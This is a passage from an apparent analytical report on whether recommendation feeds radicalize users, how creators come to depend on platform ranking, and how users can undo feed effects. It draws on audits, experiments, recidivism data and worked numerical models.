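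A platform could run the trial more easily by assigning new accounts to one feed or the other at sign-up. This would also come closer to testing the effect of joining, and people's choice of feed would no longer affect who was in each group. Tracking people after the change has ended is also practical. Luo and colleagues kept recording app use after their one-week intervention, and the unfollowing experiments measured effects six months later.

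A trial on individuals would still miss effects that spread from one person to another. Researchers would have to give everyone in a town or circle of friends the same feed to measure those effects. Felton warns that influence can leak between groups in such trials. The leakage could be large on X, because users in one town can follow and reply to people in any other.

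## Radicalization pathways

The X experiment measured opinions on current issues after seven weeks. Radicalization goes further than a change of opinion, because it changes what a person is prepared to justify. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) uses a definition by Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, in which people become more willing to accept violence against another group and to make sacrifices for their own.

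A radicalization pathway is a sequence in which each step changes both what the person seeks and what the recommender offers next. Suppose a young man watches weightlifting videos, and the app offers one whose host blames women for men's loneliness. He finishes it and looks up the host. The ranking model now predicts that he will watch similar hosts, so the app recommends them, including one who also blames immigrants. A few months later, he is searching for videos that would once have repelled him. Someone who searches for a known extremist on their first day using the app has not followed a pathway, and neither has someone who swipes past a single extremist clip.

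People who say that feeds radicalize users often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: the recommender offers extreme content, this content makes users' views more extreme, and the change is permanent. An audit of a feed can show what it offers without showing that anyone's views changed, and a change in someone's views may not last.

### Entry, exit and the long-run share

The size of an extremist audience depends on how quickly people leave as well as on how quickly they join. Let e be the share of people outside the audience who enter it each month, x the share of people inside who leave, and s the share of all users who are inside. The audience stops growing when entries equal exits:

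e × (1 − s) = x × s, so s = e / (e + x)

The table assumes that nobody is in the audience at first and that 0.1% of the people outside it enter each month.

| Monthly exit rate | Average stay | Share of users inside after one year | Long-run share | Time to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 0.7% | 1.0% | 6.5 months |
| 1% | 100 months | 1.1% | 9.1% | 5 years |
| 0 | permanent | 1.2% | 100% | 58 years |

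After one year the three cases look much alike, so a researcher who stopped then could easily miss a difference that eventually becomes ninefold or more. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the entry rate to the exit rate. If 1% leave each month, doubling the exit rate or halving the entry rate reduces the long-run share from 9.1% to 4.8%. These rates are invented, and real people differ in how likely they are to enter or leave. But even if a platform reports a tiny entry rate, readers also need the exit rate to judge the result.

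### What recommenders offer

Much of the research concerns YouTube. Ribeiro and colleagues studied 349 channels, including channels from three political communities. Members of the "Intellectual Dark Web" discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" denies supporting white supremacy but entertains its ideas, and the "Alt-right" promotes goals such as a white ethnostate.

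"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated a viewer who followed five in a row at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the viewer reached an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time by following recommended channels, but only about 0.05% by following recommended videos. These recommendations were not personalized, so real users may have seen something quite different.

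For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension logged the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels and milder "alternative" ones. When someone watched a video from an extremist channel, 41% of the recommendations were for more videos from such channels. Recommendations of extremist or alternative videos were very rare beside mainstream news and other ordinary videos, which made up about 97% of views. YouTube therefore recommended extreme content mainly to people who were already watching it.

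YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to show less of what it calls borderline content, and nobody can now rerun the earlier version. The 2020 results therefore can't show that the system critics were describing in 2018 didn't radicalize viewers.

TikTok gives recommendations a larger role because its main feed plays them one after another. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that 30 to 50% of that feed reinforces interests the system has already identified, while the rest introduces something new. The new material could lead someone toward radicalization or away from it. For the audit itself, researchers trained 25 automated accounts by having them watch political videos. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) lists an earlier audit that found a skew toward Republican content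 during the 2024 US presidential race. A skew toward a major party is very different from a skew toward extremism. The paper also lists an audit that found TikTok audits hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

Most audits describe only what a platform shows its users. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which examines whose posts Twitter made visible before it became X, states that it describes users' experience and does not strictly isolate the algorithm's effect from users' preferences.

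### Whether the offer moves people

Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked users through 72 million comments. Among those who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% commented on Alt-right videos in 2018, compared with roughly 5% of people who had started with large media channels. Two-thirds of that 12% left only one or two such comments. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos.

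These trails are good evidence that people moved, but they don't show why. A commenter might have followed a recommendation, a friend's link or a guest who appeared on both shows, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause. Their migration analysis counts people who joined the Alt-right audience but not those who left, so it can't provide an exit rate.

Browser records from 2020 show that only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About half of the visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, through other social media, search engines and similar sites. Participants who had expressed more hostility toward women in a 2018 survey watched far more of this material in 2020.

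Chen and colleagues strictly defined a "rabbit hole" as a case in which a person follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. For 1% of participants, the recommendation led to an extremist channel.

The conditions exclude subscribers because a subscription signals that a person wants the content. But a recommendation may have led to the subscription, just as X's ranked feed led some users to follow conservative accounts. If somebody discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed, their viewing in the 2020 data would count as demand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have been radicalized before 2019, and treat their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound.

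To separate the recommender's effect from the user's own preferences, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts (bots) that copied real people's viewing. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, oversampling heavy viewers of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

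On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied a user's own choices. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For those viewers, at least, the recommender moderated viewing that their own choices were making more partisan.

However, like the trials that turned off a ranked feed, this experiment can't detect a lasting influence from earlier recommendations, because the bot that copied the person would reproduce that influence. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people became established viewers, though it is strong evidence about what YouTube's recommender did next for them after 2019.

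Studies that use bots also can't measure changes in people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested for such changes in four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people used a copy of YouTube to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, and for others, two did.

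The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos chosen by liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered the share chosen by conservatives by 12 points. Opinions barely changed, and the only clear effects, both in the same experiment, were shifts on a scale from 0 to 1 of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which for some of them became increasingly extreme. According to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, which was involved in the work, these sequences did not make people's opinions more extreme.

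The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the experiments could not reliably detect shifts smaller than about 0.02 to 0.04. Suppose a weekly session moves someone by 0.005. If the effect fades as quickly as that of the presidential advertisements, with a half-life of four days, the total levels off at a negligible 0.007. If 99% of the effect carries over from each week to the next, the total levels off at 0.5, or half the scale. The experiments can't distinguish these cases. They also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and measured opinions about the minimum wage, on which even a strong opinion is not extremism.

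### Small averages and small groups

Because the average effects in these studies are close to zero, some readers conclude that recommenders do not radicalize people. Others reply that the harm falls on a very small group, so it is unlikely to show up in an average.

Experiments that measure average effects can miss rare cases of radicalization. If one viewer in 1,000 moves by 2 standard deviations (SD) and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.002 SD. Detecting that would take about 3.9 million people in each group. Liu and colleagues' experiments would have included about nine such viewers, spread across different conditions. Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a feed draws 100 people out of extremism and 100 others into it, the average may not change, but the benefit of drawing people out does not make up for a killing by one of those drawn in.

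Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately looked at the heaviest far-right viewers, where many people would expect the most harm, and found that the recommender moderated viewing the most in that group. This counts against the idea that YouTube was driving such people further, at least in early 2023, when the study's bots ran. Critics can always argue that a study missed harm in a smaller group.

This research provides much less evidence about new entrants. The main experiment included 32 centrist histories, far too few to detect an entry rate of 0.1% a month. In Chen and colleagues' data, the 1% who followed a recommendation into an extremist channel were about a dozen people. The same share of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 2.5 million, though many of them may have watched one video and left, and the number who stayed is unknown.

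Counting the people who take a defined step toward extremism would be more informative than averaging everyone's opinions. Suppose 0.1% of users would subscribe to an extremist channel anyway, and a particular feed doubles that share. An experiment would need about 23,500 people per group to detect the increase, which is a large sample for a university but a small one for a platform. It would also have to keep following the new subscribers to learn how many unsubscribe.

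### Whether people come back

Recommendations can change quickly when a user starts watching different videos. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from the history of a far-right viewer and then switch to the history of a centrist one. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those of a centrist user. The same was true of bots that had first watched 120 videos from a far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly. It still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 videos from the centrist history, and it took longer to change for bots that had watched more videos from a far-right history.

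The researchers call this forgetting, but it doesn't measure a viewer's memory or beliefs. The bots switched because they were programmed to. A person who has come to believe what the far-right videos claim may never choose to watch 30 centrist ones, or may watch them and still believe it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that viewers rarely move from extremist videos back to milder ones, because 3.8% of visits to extremist videos came directly from alternative ones, while only 0.8% of visits to alternative videos came from extremist ones. But alternative videos had six times as many views. Moves from alternative to extremist videos made up about 0.019% of all viewing, and moves in the other direction about 0.024%, so the traffic was roughly equal. These figures count clicks made minutes apart and don't show whether anyone left the extremist audience for good.

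Better evidence on leaving comes from former members of extremist movements, although they were far more committed than most viewers. For *Addicted to Hate*, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former members of American white supremacist groups. Of these, 74 had substantial difficulty leaving, and 62 described urges to return or some kind of relapse. One man said he had learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it. After leaving the movement, one woman argued with a fast-food worker over an order, shouted a racist insult at the worker and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. Another man, now married to a Black woman, still enjoyed neo-Nazi music.

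The interviewees were all former members whom the researchers found through contacts and referrals. The interviews therefore show what can remain after people leave, but not how many members leave.

Criminal records include people who may not have left extremism, but they measure offenses, not beliefs. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) followed 407 people convicted of terrorism offenses. Courts later convicted 18.7% of them of a new offense of any kind, most often a traffic violation, and 2.5% of a new terrorism offense. Adjusted for different follow-up times, an estimated slightly more than 20% reoffended within five years of their first conviction. The risk then fell sharply for the rest. In the United States, *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* found that 11 of 354 released offenders, or 3.1%, had reoffended.

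These rates may be too low. Some people emigrate, die, remain in prison or commit crimes that nobody detects, and follow-up is often short. An earlier analysis of the Belgian records put reoffending of any kind at 9.9%. The figure nearly doubled after researchers added four more years of data and excluded people convicted in their absence, who are hard to trace. But CEP, a European probation organization, describes a review of 557 jihadi convicts in Belgium that found renewed involvement in terrorism among fewer than 5%.

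Relapse also varies by movement. Jensen, Doody and Akers (2024), in *Risk and Rehabilitation*, examined more than 1,800 people who had been in prison or on probation for extremist crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2022. Of these, 18.1% reoffended, and about 13% committed a new extremist crime. The reoffending rate was 7.7% for people linked to international jihadism and 18.9% for white supremacists. *New data shows risk of recidivism is high among extremists*, from START, the research consortium where Jensen works, covers 300 people who eventually left extremism. Nearly half had committed several ideologically motivated crimes before leaving.

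Relapse lowers the effective exit rate. If 10% of an extremist audience leave each month but half of them return immediately, the long-run share in the earlier example rises from about 1% to about 2%.

How people leave extremism seems to depend on what keeps them in it. Jensen and colleagues found that former prisoners without extremist relatives or partners were more likely to leave if they got counseling or treatment for drug use and found steady work. People who had such relatives or partners but had not been imprisoned left when they became disillusioned and cut those ties. People who had been imprisoned and also had extremist relatives or partners were much less likely to leave. DeMichele, Simi and Blee (2025) interviewed 47 former members of violent American groups for *Becoming an Ex-Extremist* and linked their change of identity to shame, embarrassment and guilt. A feed could perhaps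 show someone material that disillusions them, but it can't give them a job or new friends.

Some harms continue after a person gives up extremist views. A criminal record and the stigma of past extremism make it harder to find work and housing. Cutting ties with extremist friends can leave a person isolated, and court-ordered monitoring of internet use rules out many jobs. These harms create a form of lock-in because members who foresee them have a reason to stay.

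### Violence and Facebook in Myanmar

A killing cannot be undone even if the killer later changes their mind, so low rates of relapse can coexist with severe harm. *Doing it again* (Hacker and Pisoiu, 2024) examines jihadi attacks in Europe from 2014 to 2022 and finds that those by repeat terrorism offenders caused significantly more casualties.

The gravest accusation against a recommender is that Facebook's contributed to the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The country's security forces began the campaign in August 2017 and drove more than 700,000 people across the border, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar's Rohingya*. Cameron and DeGeurin, in *Meta's Toxic Algorithm 'Substantially Contributed' to Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar*, cite an estimate of more than 25,000 deaths.

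A UN investigation called Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya "significant". Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) goes further and alleges that the company's algorithms actively promoted content that incited violence against the Rohingya in the months and years before the attacks. Facebook had conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite offline violence. The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022) describes the difference between Facebook's admission and Amnesty's accusation as one between omission and commission.

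There is strong evidence that Meta, then called Facebook, did too little to moderate content in Myanmar. Amnesty International reports that in mid-2014 the company had only one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, who worked in Dublin. As for whether the company actively contributed to the harm, The Hill's *Facebook amplified hate before Rohingya massacre* reports that Meta's own research in 2016 found that its recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism. As The Hill describes it, the finding is about extremism in general and doesn't measure what happened in Myanmar.

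No one knows how many people would have died if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order. Myanmar's army carried out the campaign against the Rohingya, and its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, denied in a Facebook post that they existed as a people. His followers could have seen that post without any ranking, but ranking could have spread such posts to people who did not follow him and made hatred of the Rohingya look more common than it was. An experiment on individual users would miss much of this harm, because the victims need not have used Facebook.

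Facebook has removed the pages of senior figures in Myanmar's military, including Min Aung Hlaing, which limits what they can post there. Some refugees may be able to go home if Myanmar becomes safe for them.

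## Creators who depend on one platform's ranking

Cooks, musicians, newspapers and the hosts of extremist channels all need an audience. On a ranked feed, the recommender largely determines how many people see their work, so it also influences what they make. When a platform changes its ranking, some of them may lose their livelihood, and their audiences may be worse off too.

### What a creator can't take along

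The cook described earlier has spent five years building an audience on one app. She began with long lessons, noticed that thirty-second clips of cheap dinners drew far more views, and switched to those. She bought lights, learned to edit for the format and left her restaurant job. The app now brings in 3,000 a month. If she leaves, she keeps the lights and the skills but has no way to contact her followers outside the app. The app's record of who enjoys her clips, which helps it find new viewers for her, is no use anywhere else.

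Suppose she moves to a rival app, keeps 20% of her income at first, and then grows it by 10% a month. She starts at 600 and has to multiply that by five, which takes ln(5) / ln(1.1) = 16.9 months. For 17 months she therefore earns less than before, and over that time she loses

17 × 3,000 − 600 × (1.1^17 − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 26,700

or almost nine months of her old income. If she needs 2,000 a month to live on, she will have to draw about 11,300 from savings before the new app covers her costs. The old app can take advantage of this. If her income on the new app would level off at 3,000 and she plans three years ahead, the old app could cut her income by about 740 a month before she would do better by leaving.

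Creators can be locked in to a platform without a lasting change in the supply of content available to everyone else, and the reverse is also true. If one cook gives up, ten others may post similar recipes within a week, and viewers will hardly notice. But if every cook on the app switches from lessons to thirty-second clips, all of them may prosper while the lessons disappear. The platform could later rank lessons higher, and some cooks would probably make them again. A newspaper that has closed is harder to bring back, because its reporters have taken other jobs and its readers have formed other habits.

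### How creators respond to a ranking rule

Some researchers model creators as players in a game whose rules the recommender sets. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, assume that each creator wants as many views as possible and that a user's chance of seeing item i depends on how well it matches their tastes:

chance of seeing item i = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ)

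Here sᵢ is the item's score for that user, and the sum covers all competing items. The temperature τ (tau) sets how evenly the recommender spreads attention. If two items score 0.9 and 0.6, the better match gets 95% of the views when τ is 0.1 and only 57% when τ is 1. Engineers may raise τ to explore, which means showing lower-scoring items to learn more about them.

In this model, a lot of exploration makes creators converge on content with broad appeal, while a little leads them to specialize. When there is a lot of exploration, being the perfect match for a small group earns few extra views, so a creator does better by raising the average score across all users. Creators may also never settle on what to make, because in some cases at least one of them could always gain by switching to something else.

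These results assume that creators know what users want, respond rationally and fully control how the recommender represents their work. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is the least realistic. The results also assume that the recommender and the users stay fixed while the creators adapt.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who each make one item, choosing its genre and quality, with higher quality costing more. The platform shows every user the item that suits them best. Whether creators specialize depends on how much users' tastes differ and how steeply costs rise with quality, but not on the number of creators. In an example with two users whose tastes don't overlap, all creators can settle on a single genre only if doubling quality at most quadruples the cost. If costs rise more steeply, pleasing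 both users becomes too expensive. Competition eliminates profit when all creators make the same genre, but specialists can still make money. The model assumes that the platform knows every user's tastes exactly and that those tastes never change.

There is field evidence that creators make their content different from their rivals' when it pays. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2024) found that YouTubers who became able to show more ads made their videos less like their competitors'.

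Neither model includes a cost of switching between kinds of content, so if a platform restored its old ranking rule, creators in these models could return to their old content at no extra cost. To represent lasting damage, a model needs to include a change that creators can't undo.

### When creators leave for good

In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) model a platform that people can quit permanently. A creator quits if too few users see their work, and a user quits if the recommendations are too far from their tastes. In one example, there are two creators who each need an audience of three, and six users who each see one creator per round. In terms of topics, two users like only gardening, three like only football, and the sixth likes both but prefers football. A perfect match produces 1 unit of engagement, while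 the sixth user produces 0.87 with football and 0.5 with gardening.

| Ranking rule | Engagement in round 1 | In round 2 | In every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each user their favorite | 5.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Show the sixth user gardening | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

Under the first rule, the gardening creator has an audience of only two and quits after round 1. The two gardening fans then see nothing they like and quit too. If the platform then switched to the second rule, it would still get only 3.87, because no gardening creator remains.

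A trial that lasted one round would have favored the first rule. Hron and colleagues note that an ordinary comparison between two versions of a real feed can also miss how creators respond, because creators take time to adapt and a platform can't easily assign them to separate groups. They suggest simulating how creators will react before launching a change.

Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that showing everyone their favorites can, in the worst case, lose nearly all of the engagement that a farsighted rule would keep. Finding the best farsighted rule, or even one guaranteed to come within a fixed fraction of it, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A simpler rule that first finds viewers for the creators with the smallest potential audiences did well in simulations.

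The model leaves out much that would make the result less severe. Its creators can't change what they make, those who quit never return, and in the main version no new ones arrive. On a large platform, another gardener would probably replace one who quit. The model fits best where replacements are scarce, such as news in a minority language. Departures can also spread from one creator to another. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a study of Twitch, a live-streaming platform, in which smaller creators of similar content put in less effort after a star left.

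### How early visibility picks winners

A creator's early audience may depend a lot on luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads.

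The two experiments had about 700 people in each world. In the first, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, the eight worlds ranked them by number of downloads.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity. But its participants were also 74% female, compared with 36% in the first, so the ordering may not explain all of the increase. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

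*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of visibility more directly. Researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

In Music Lab, as the first study is known, everyone in a world saw the same list, whereas a recommender makes a different list for each user. Personalized lists might spread success more widely, because a song that few people like can still reach those few. But early luck can also matter more on a real platform, because a band that gets no listeners in its first year may break up, whereas every song in the experiment stayed available to the end, however badly it did. The band's outcome is then path dependent, and later improvements to the ranking won't help it.

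### Facebook's 2018 change and the turn to video

At the start of 2018, Facebook began to favor posts likely to attract comments, reshares and emotional reactions, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Hron and colleagues cite press reports that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive material, and that it led to more negative political messaging in Poland.

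*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that after the update, engagement with news rose, the sources liberals and conservatives read overlapped less, and the quality of the news declined. The study can't determine how much of this the new weights caused, or whether publishers changed what they wrote or users saw a different selection.

Publishers also had to keep up with other changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists Facebook's announcements, including a December 2017 measure against posts that beg for likes, a January 2018 measure favoring trusted news sources and a March 2018 measure favoring local news. According to the paper, later changes made news less visible overall between 2021 and 2024. A newsroom that had hired people to write for Facebook in 2018 could have lost its audience there a few years later.

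The turn to video is the best-known case of publishers reorganizing around a feed. In 2016 and 2017, several American publishers laid off writers and hired video producers, partly because they expected Facebook to favor video. One of them, the news site Mic, laid off most of its staff in November 2018, soon after Facebook decided not to renew a video series Mic made for it.

It is hard to say how much of publishers' turn to video was due to ranking. *Which Factors Impact Engagement on News Articles on Facebook?* (2019) examined popular news pages and found that video made up 23% of Breitbart's posts and 78% of ABC News's. Its results hint that Facebook strongly favored video, but the study didn't control for enough other influences to establish this. Publishers also had a reason to make video because advertisers paid more for it, and some of the publishers that closed might have failed anyway.

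### Lost income on YouTube

Better causal evidence comes from YouTube, though it concerns payment rather than ranking. In 2017 advertisers boycotted the platform because their ads had appeared beside hate speech. YouTube responded by restricting which videos and creators could earn ad revenue, and creators called the episode the "Adpocalypse".

In January 2018, YouTube announced that members of its partner program would need at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Those who fell short would lose their share of advertising revenue a month later. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) compared German creators just below the subscriber threshold with otherwise similar creators just above it. Over the next six months, those who lost access to the program uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month, a large drop given the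 sample average of 3.2. They also covered fewer topics.

Lost income can't explain much of the drop in uploads, since 99% of the affected creators had earned less than $100 in the previous year, according to YouTube. The drop appeared only among the more experienced half of the sample. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that these people had come to think of themselves as YouTubers and took the decision as a rejection. If so, paying them again might not restore their motivation. YouTube let creators reapply once they met the new requirements, but the study doesn't show whether those who were readmitted went back to uploading as often as before.

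About 46% of the creators in the researchers' original data had left the platform by late 2020. However, those who left were less likely to have lost access than those who stayed, so most probably quit for other reasons, such as a lack of time. Rasskazova (2026), in *Content demonetisation and creators' participation*, studied the first round of restrictions in 2017 and found that affected creators cut their weekly output by 10%. Between March and October 2017, 3.3% of the creators in the sample became inactive.

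Some creators found another source of income. Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues (2026), in *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere*, followed about 8,400 video creators on Patreon, where fans pay a monthly subscription. After YouTube tightened its rules, creators with a YouTube channel made more posts for paying members, and their membership income grew about 9% faster per month than that of similar creators without a known channel. They kept using YouTube to find new viewers. Membership income protects creators from changes in how YouTube pays, but much less from changes in how it ranks videos, because new subscribers still have to discover them somewhere.

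Patreon income is also very unevenly distributed. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) analyzed data on 104,719 creators from 2018, 2021 and 2024 and found that earnings were about as concentrated as income from capital, which is much more concentrated than wages. Where the top earners pulled furthest ahead, their gains came disproportionately from the middle tier. Ranking is only one possible cause, since different kinds of creators choose different platforms. But people in the middle are the most likely to depend on this income without the savings to get through a move to another platform.

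### Competition from AI-generated content

Creators now also compete with content that costs almost nothing to make. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock-image platform that began to accept AI-generated images in December 2022. The platform still barred them from some markets because of legal concerns about brand names, so the researchers could compare markets with and without AI images. Where the platform allowed AI images, the number of active sellers per month rose by 88% and total sales by 39%, but the number of people selling non-AI images fell by about 23%. In small niche markets, production shifted almost completely to AI.

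This gave buyers more variety and somewhat better images. The study doesn't show what human photographers did next, so it's unclear whether their loss is lasting. Those who still own a camera could return if the platform changed its policy, though anyone who has retrained for another job, such as nursing, probably won't.

Theoretical work suggests that creators of mid-quality work are the most exposed. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which cheap AI content drives some producers out and takes over part of the market. Human work survives in a separate segment, but the middle range of quality shrinks. Paying creators for the use of their work in training AI may not protect them. In the model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), a platform sells as much AI content as it can without driving creators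 away, so it can sell more if the payments make creators willing to stay with fewer sales.

### Whether this is ordinary business risk

People in every trade lose customers when conditions change. A café may fail because the city moves a bus stop, and few would say the city has irreversibly harmed the café's owner. The cook chose to depend on one app, earned good money from it for years, and can go back to working in a restaurant. Platforms also have to be free to improve their ranking, and any change that helps some creators will hurt others.

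For most individual losses this objection is convincing. The cook's 26,700 is money, which savings or compensation could replace. A creator has a stronger complaint if the platform makes leaving harder than it needs to be. A café owner who moves can put the new address in the window, but Amazon has barred sellers from sending buyers outside links, phone numbers or email addresses in direct messages, a rule examined in *Disintermediation Governance and Complementor Innovation*. Amazon has reasons for this, since it earns nothing from sales made elsewhere, but the rule makes it hard for sellers to tell customers where to go.

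The objection also considers only the creator and the platform. When a local newspaper closes because a feed stopped sending it readers, everyone in town loses its reporting on the council, including people who have never used the feed. They never accepted the business risk that the publisher did. Changes in what gets produced therefore deserve more concern than most creators' lost earnings, though a claim of harm still needs evidence that nothing comparable has replaced what disappeared.

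### Portable audiences and notice

Creators could lose less by leaving a platform if it let them take their followers along or announced ranking changes in advance. The table applies both remedies to the cook, assuming she can use the notice period to start building an audience on the new app while still earning her full income on the old one.

| Situation | Months below her old income | Income lost |
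|---|---|---|
| Keeps 20%, no notice | 17 | 26,700 |
| Keeps 20%, one month's notice | 16 | 24,300 |
| Keeps 20%, six months' notice | 11 | 13,300 |
| Keeps 30%, no notice | 13 | 16,900 |
| Keeps 50%, no notice | 8 | 6,800 |

A portable audience helps the cook a great deal if it lets her keep half her income. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, shows that this is technically possible, since users can move to another server and bring their followers with them. But on feeds that recommend many posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, followers provide only part of a creator's views. If followers account for 30% of the cook's income, bringing all of them would get her no further than the fourth row. They would also have to agree to the transfer and use the new app. In the Patreon evidence, creators could move their most loyal fans but still relied on YouTube to find new ones.

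A month's notice, as YouTube gave in 2018, saves the creator less than a tenth of her loss. Six months' notice would halve the loss, but a platform can't always wait that long. If Facebook had given six months' notice of its measure against posts in which people beg for likes, those people would have had time to find a way around it. Longer notice is more reasonable for changes that affect honest creators, such as a decision to show less news.

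Creators also need to understand what has changed. *Tiered Governance and Demonetization* describes YouTubers who developed their own theories about why they had lost advertising money, because the platform's rules were unclear. When a ranking changes, even the platform may not know why, since a model that engineers keep retraining can start to favor another format without anyone deciding that it should. Outside audits could help. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), which measured how commenting affects the order of posts on Reddit's r/popular feed, argues that such measurements would give creators a better basis than guesswork for deciding what to make.

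## Resets, retraining and court-ordered repair

Creators can be warned before a ranking changes, but viewers mostly have to repair the effects of a feed afterwards. They can use the app's controls, ask the platform to delete the data it has recorded, or go to court. Platforms can also retrain the model or run a campaign to encourage better habits. These remedies act on different things, and some work only while somebody keeps using them.

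### Telling the recommender to stop

The viewer in the fasting example could start by marking every fasting clip "Not interested". Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, tested how well such signals work on TikTok. They found a way to run controlled experiments inside the mobile app with their own accounts, which could send explicit signals, such as pressing a button, and implicit ones, such as how long they watched a video. Because the researchers decided what each account did, they could see how the feed responded to a signal without a real person's changing tastes affecting the result.

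TikTok's recommender changed how much personalized content it showed in response to both kinds of signal. Pressing "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but the researchers describe the button as buried in the interface. Once the accounts stopped signaling that they disliked a topic, it came to dominate many of their feeds again. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes this as a gradual relapse that happens unless the user keeps giving the same feedback.

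At least two mechanisms could explain the relapse. TikTok may keep a long-term estimate of each user's interests, which recent feedback outweighs only for a while. Or it may deliberately show the topic again after a pause, in case the user has changed their mind. Someone who hides football after their team loses a final may be glad to see it return a month later, but someone recovering from an eating disorder would probably never want related videos to return.

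Some researchers use the term "Barrier-to-Exit" for the effort a user has to make before a recommender accepts that their preferences have changed. The idea fits the definition of irreversibility used here, because it treats the cost of getting back as something to measure. A simple model shows how the barrier can arise. Suppose the recommender keeps a running estimate of a viewer's interest in fasting clips, between 0 and 1, and updates it after each clip:

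new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × response

Suppose an app's estimate of a viewer's interest in fasting clips starts at 0.9, and the app stops recommending the clips when the estimate falls below 0.3. The estimate moves 5% of the way to 1 each time the viewer finishes a clip, and 5% of the way to 0 each time they press "Not interested". The viewer has to press the button 22 times to stop the recommendations, which brings the estimate to 0.29. If a friend then sends a fasting clip and the viewer watches it to the end, the estimate rises to 0.33, and the recommendations resume until the viewer presses the button twice more.

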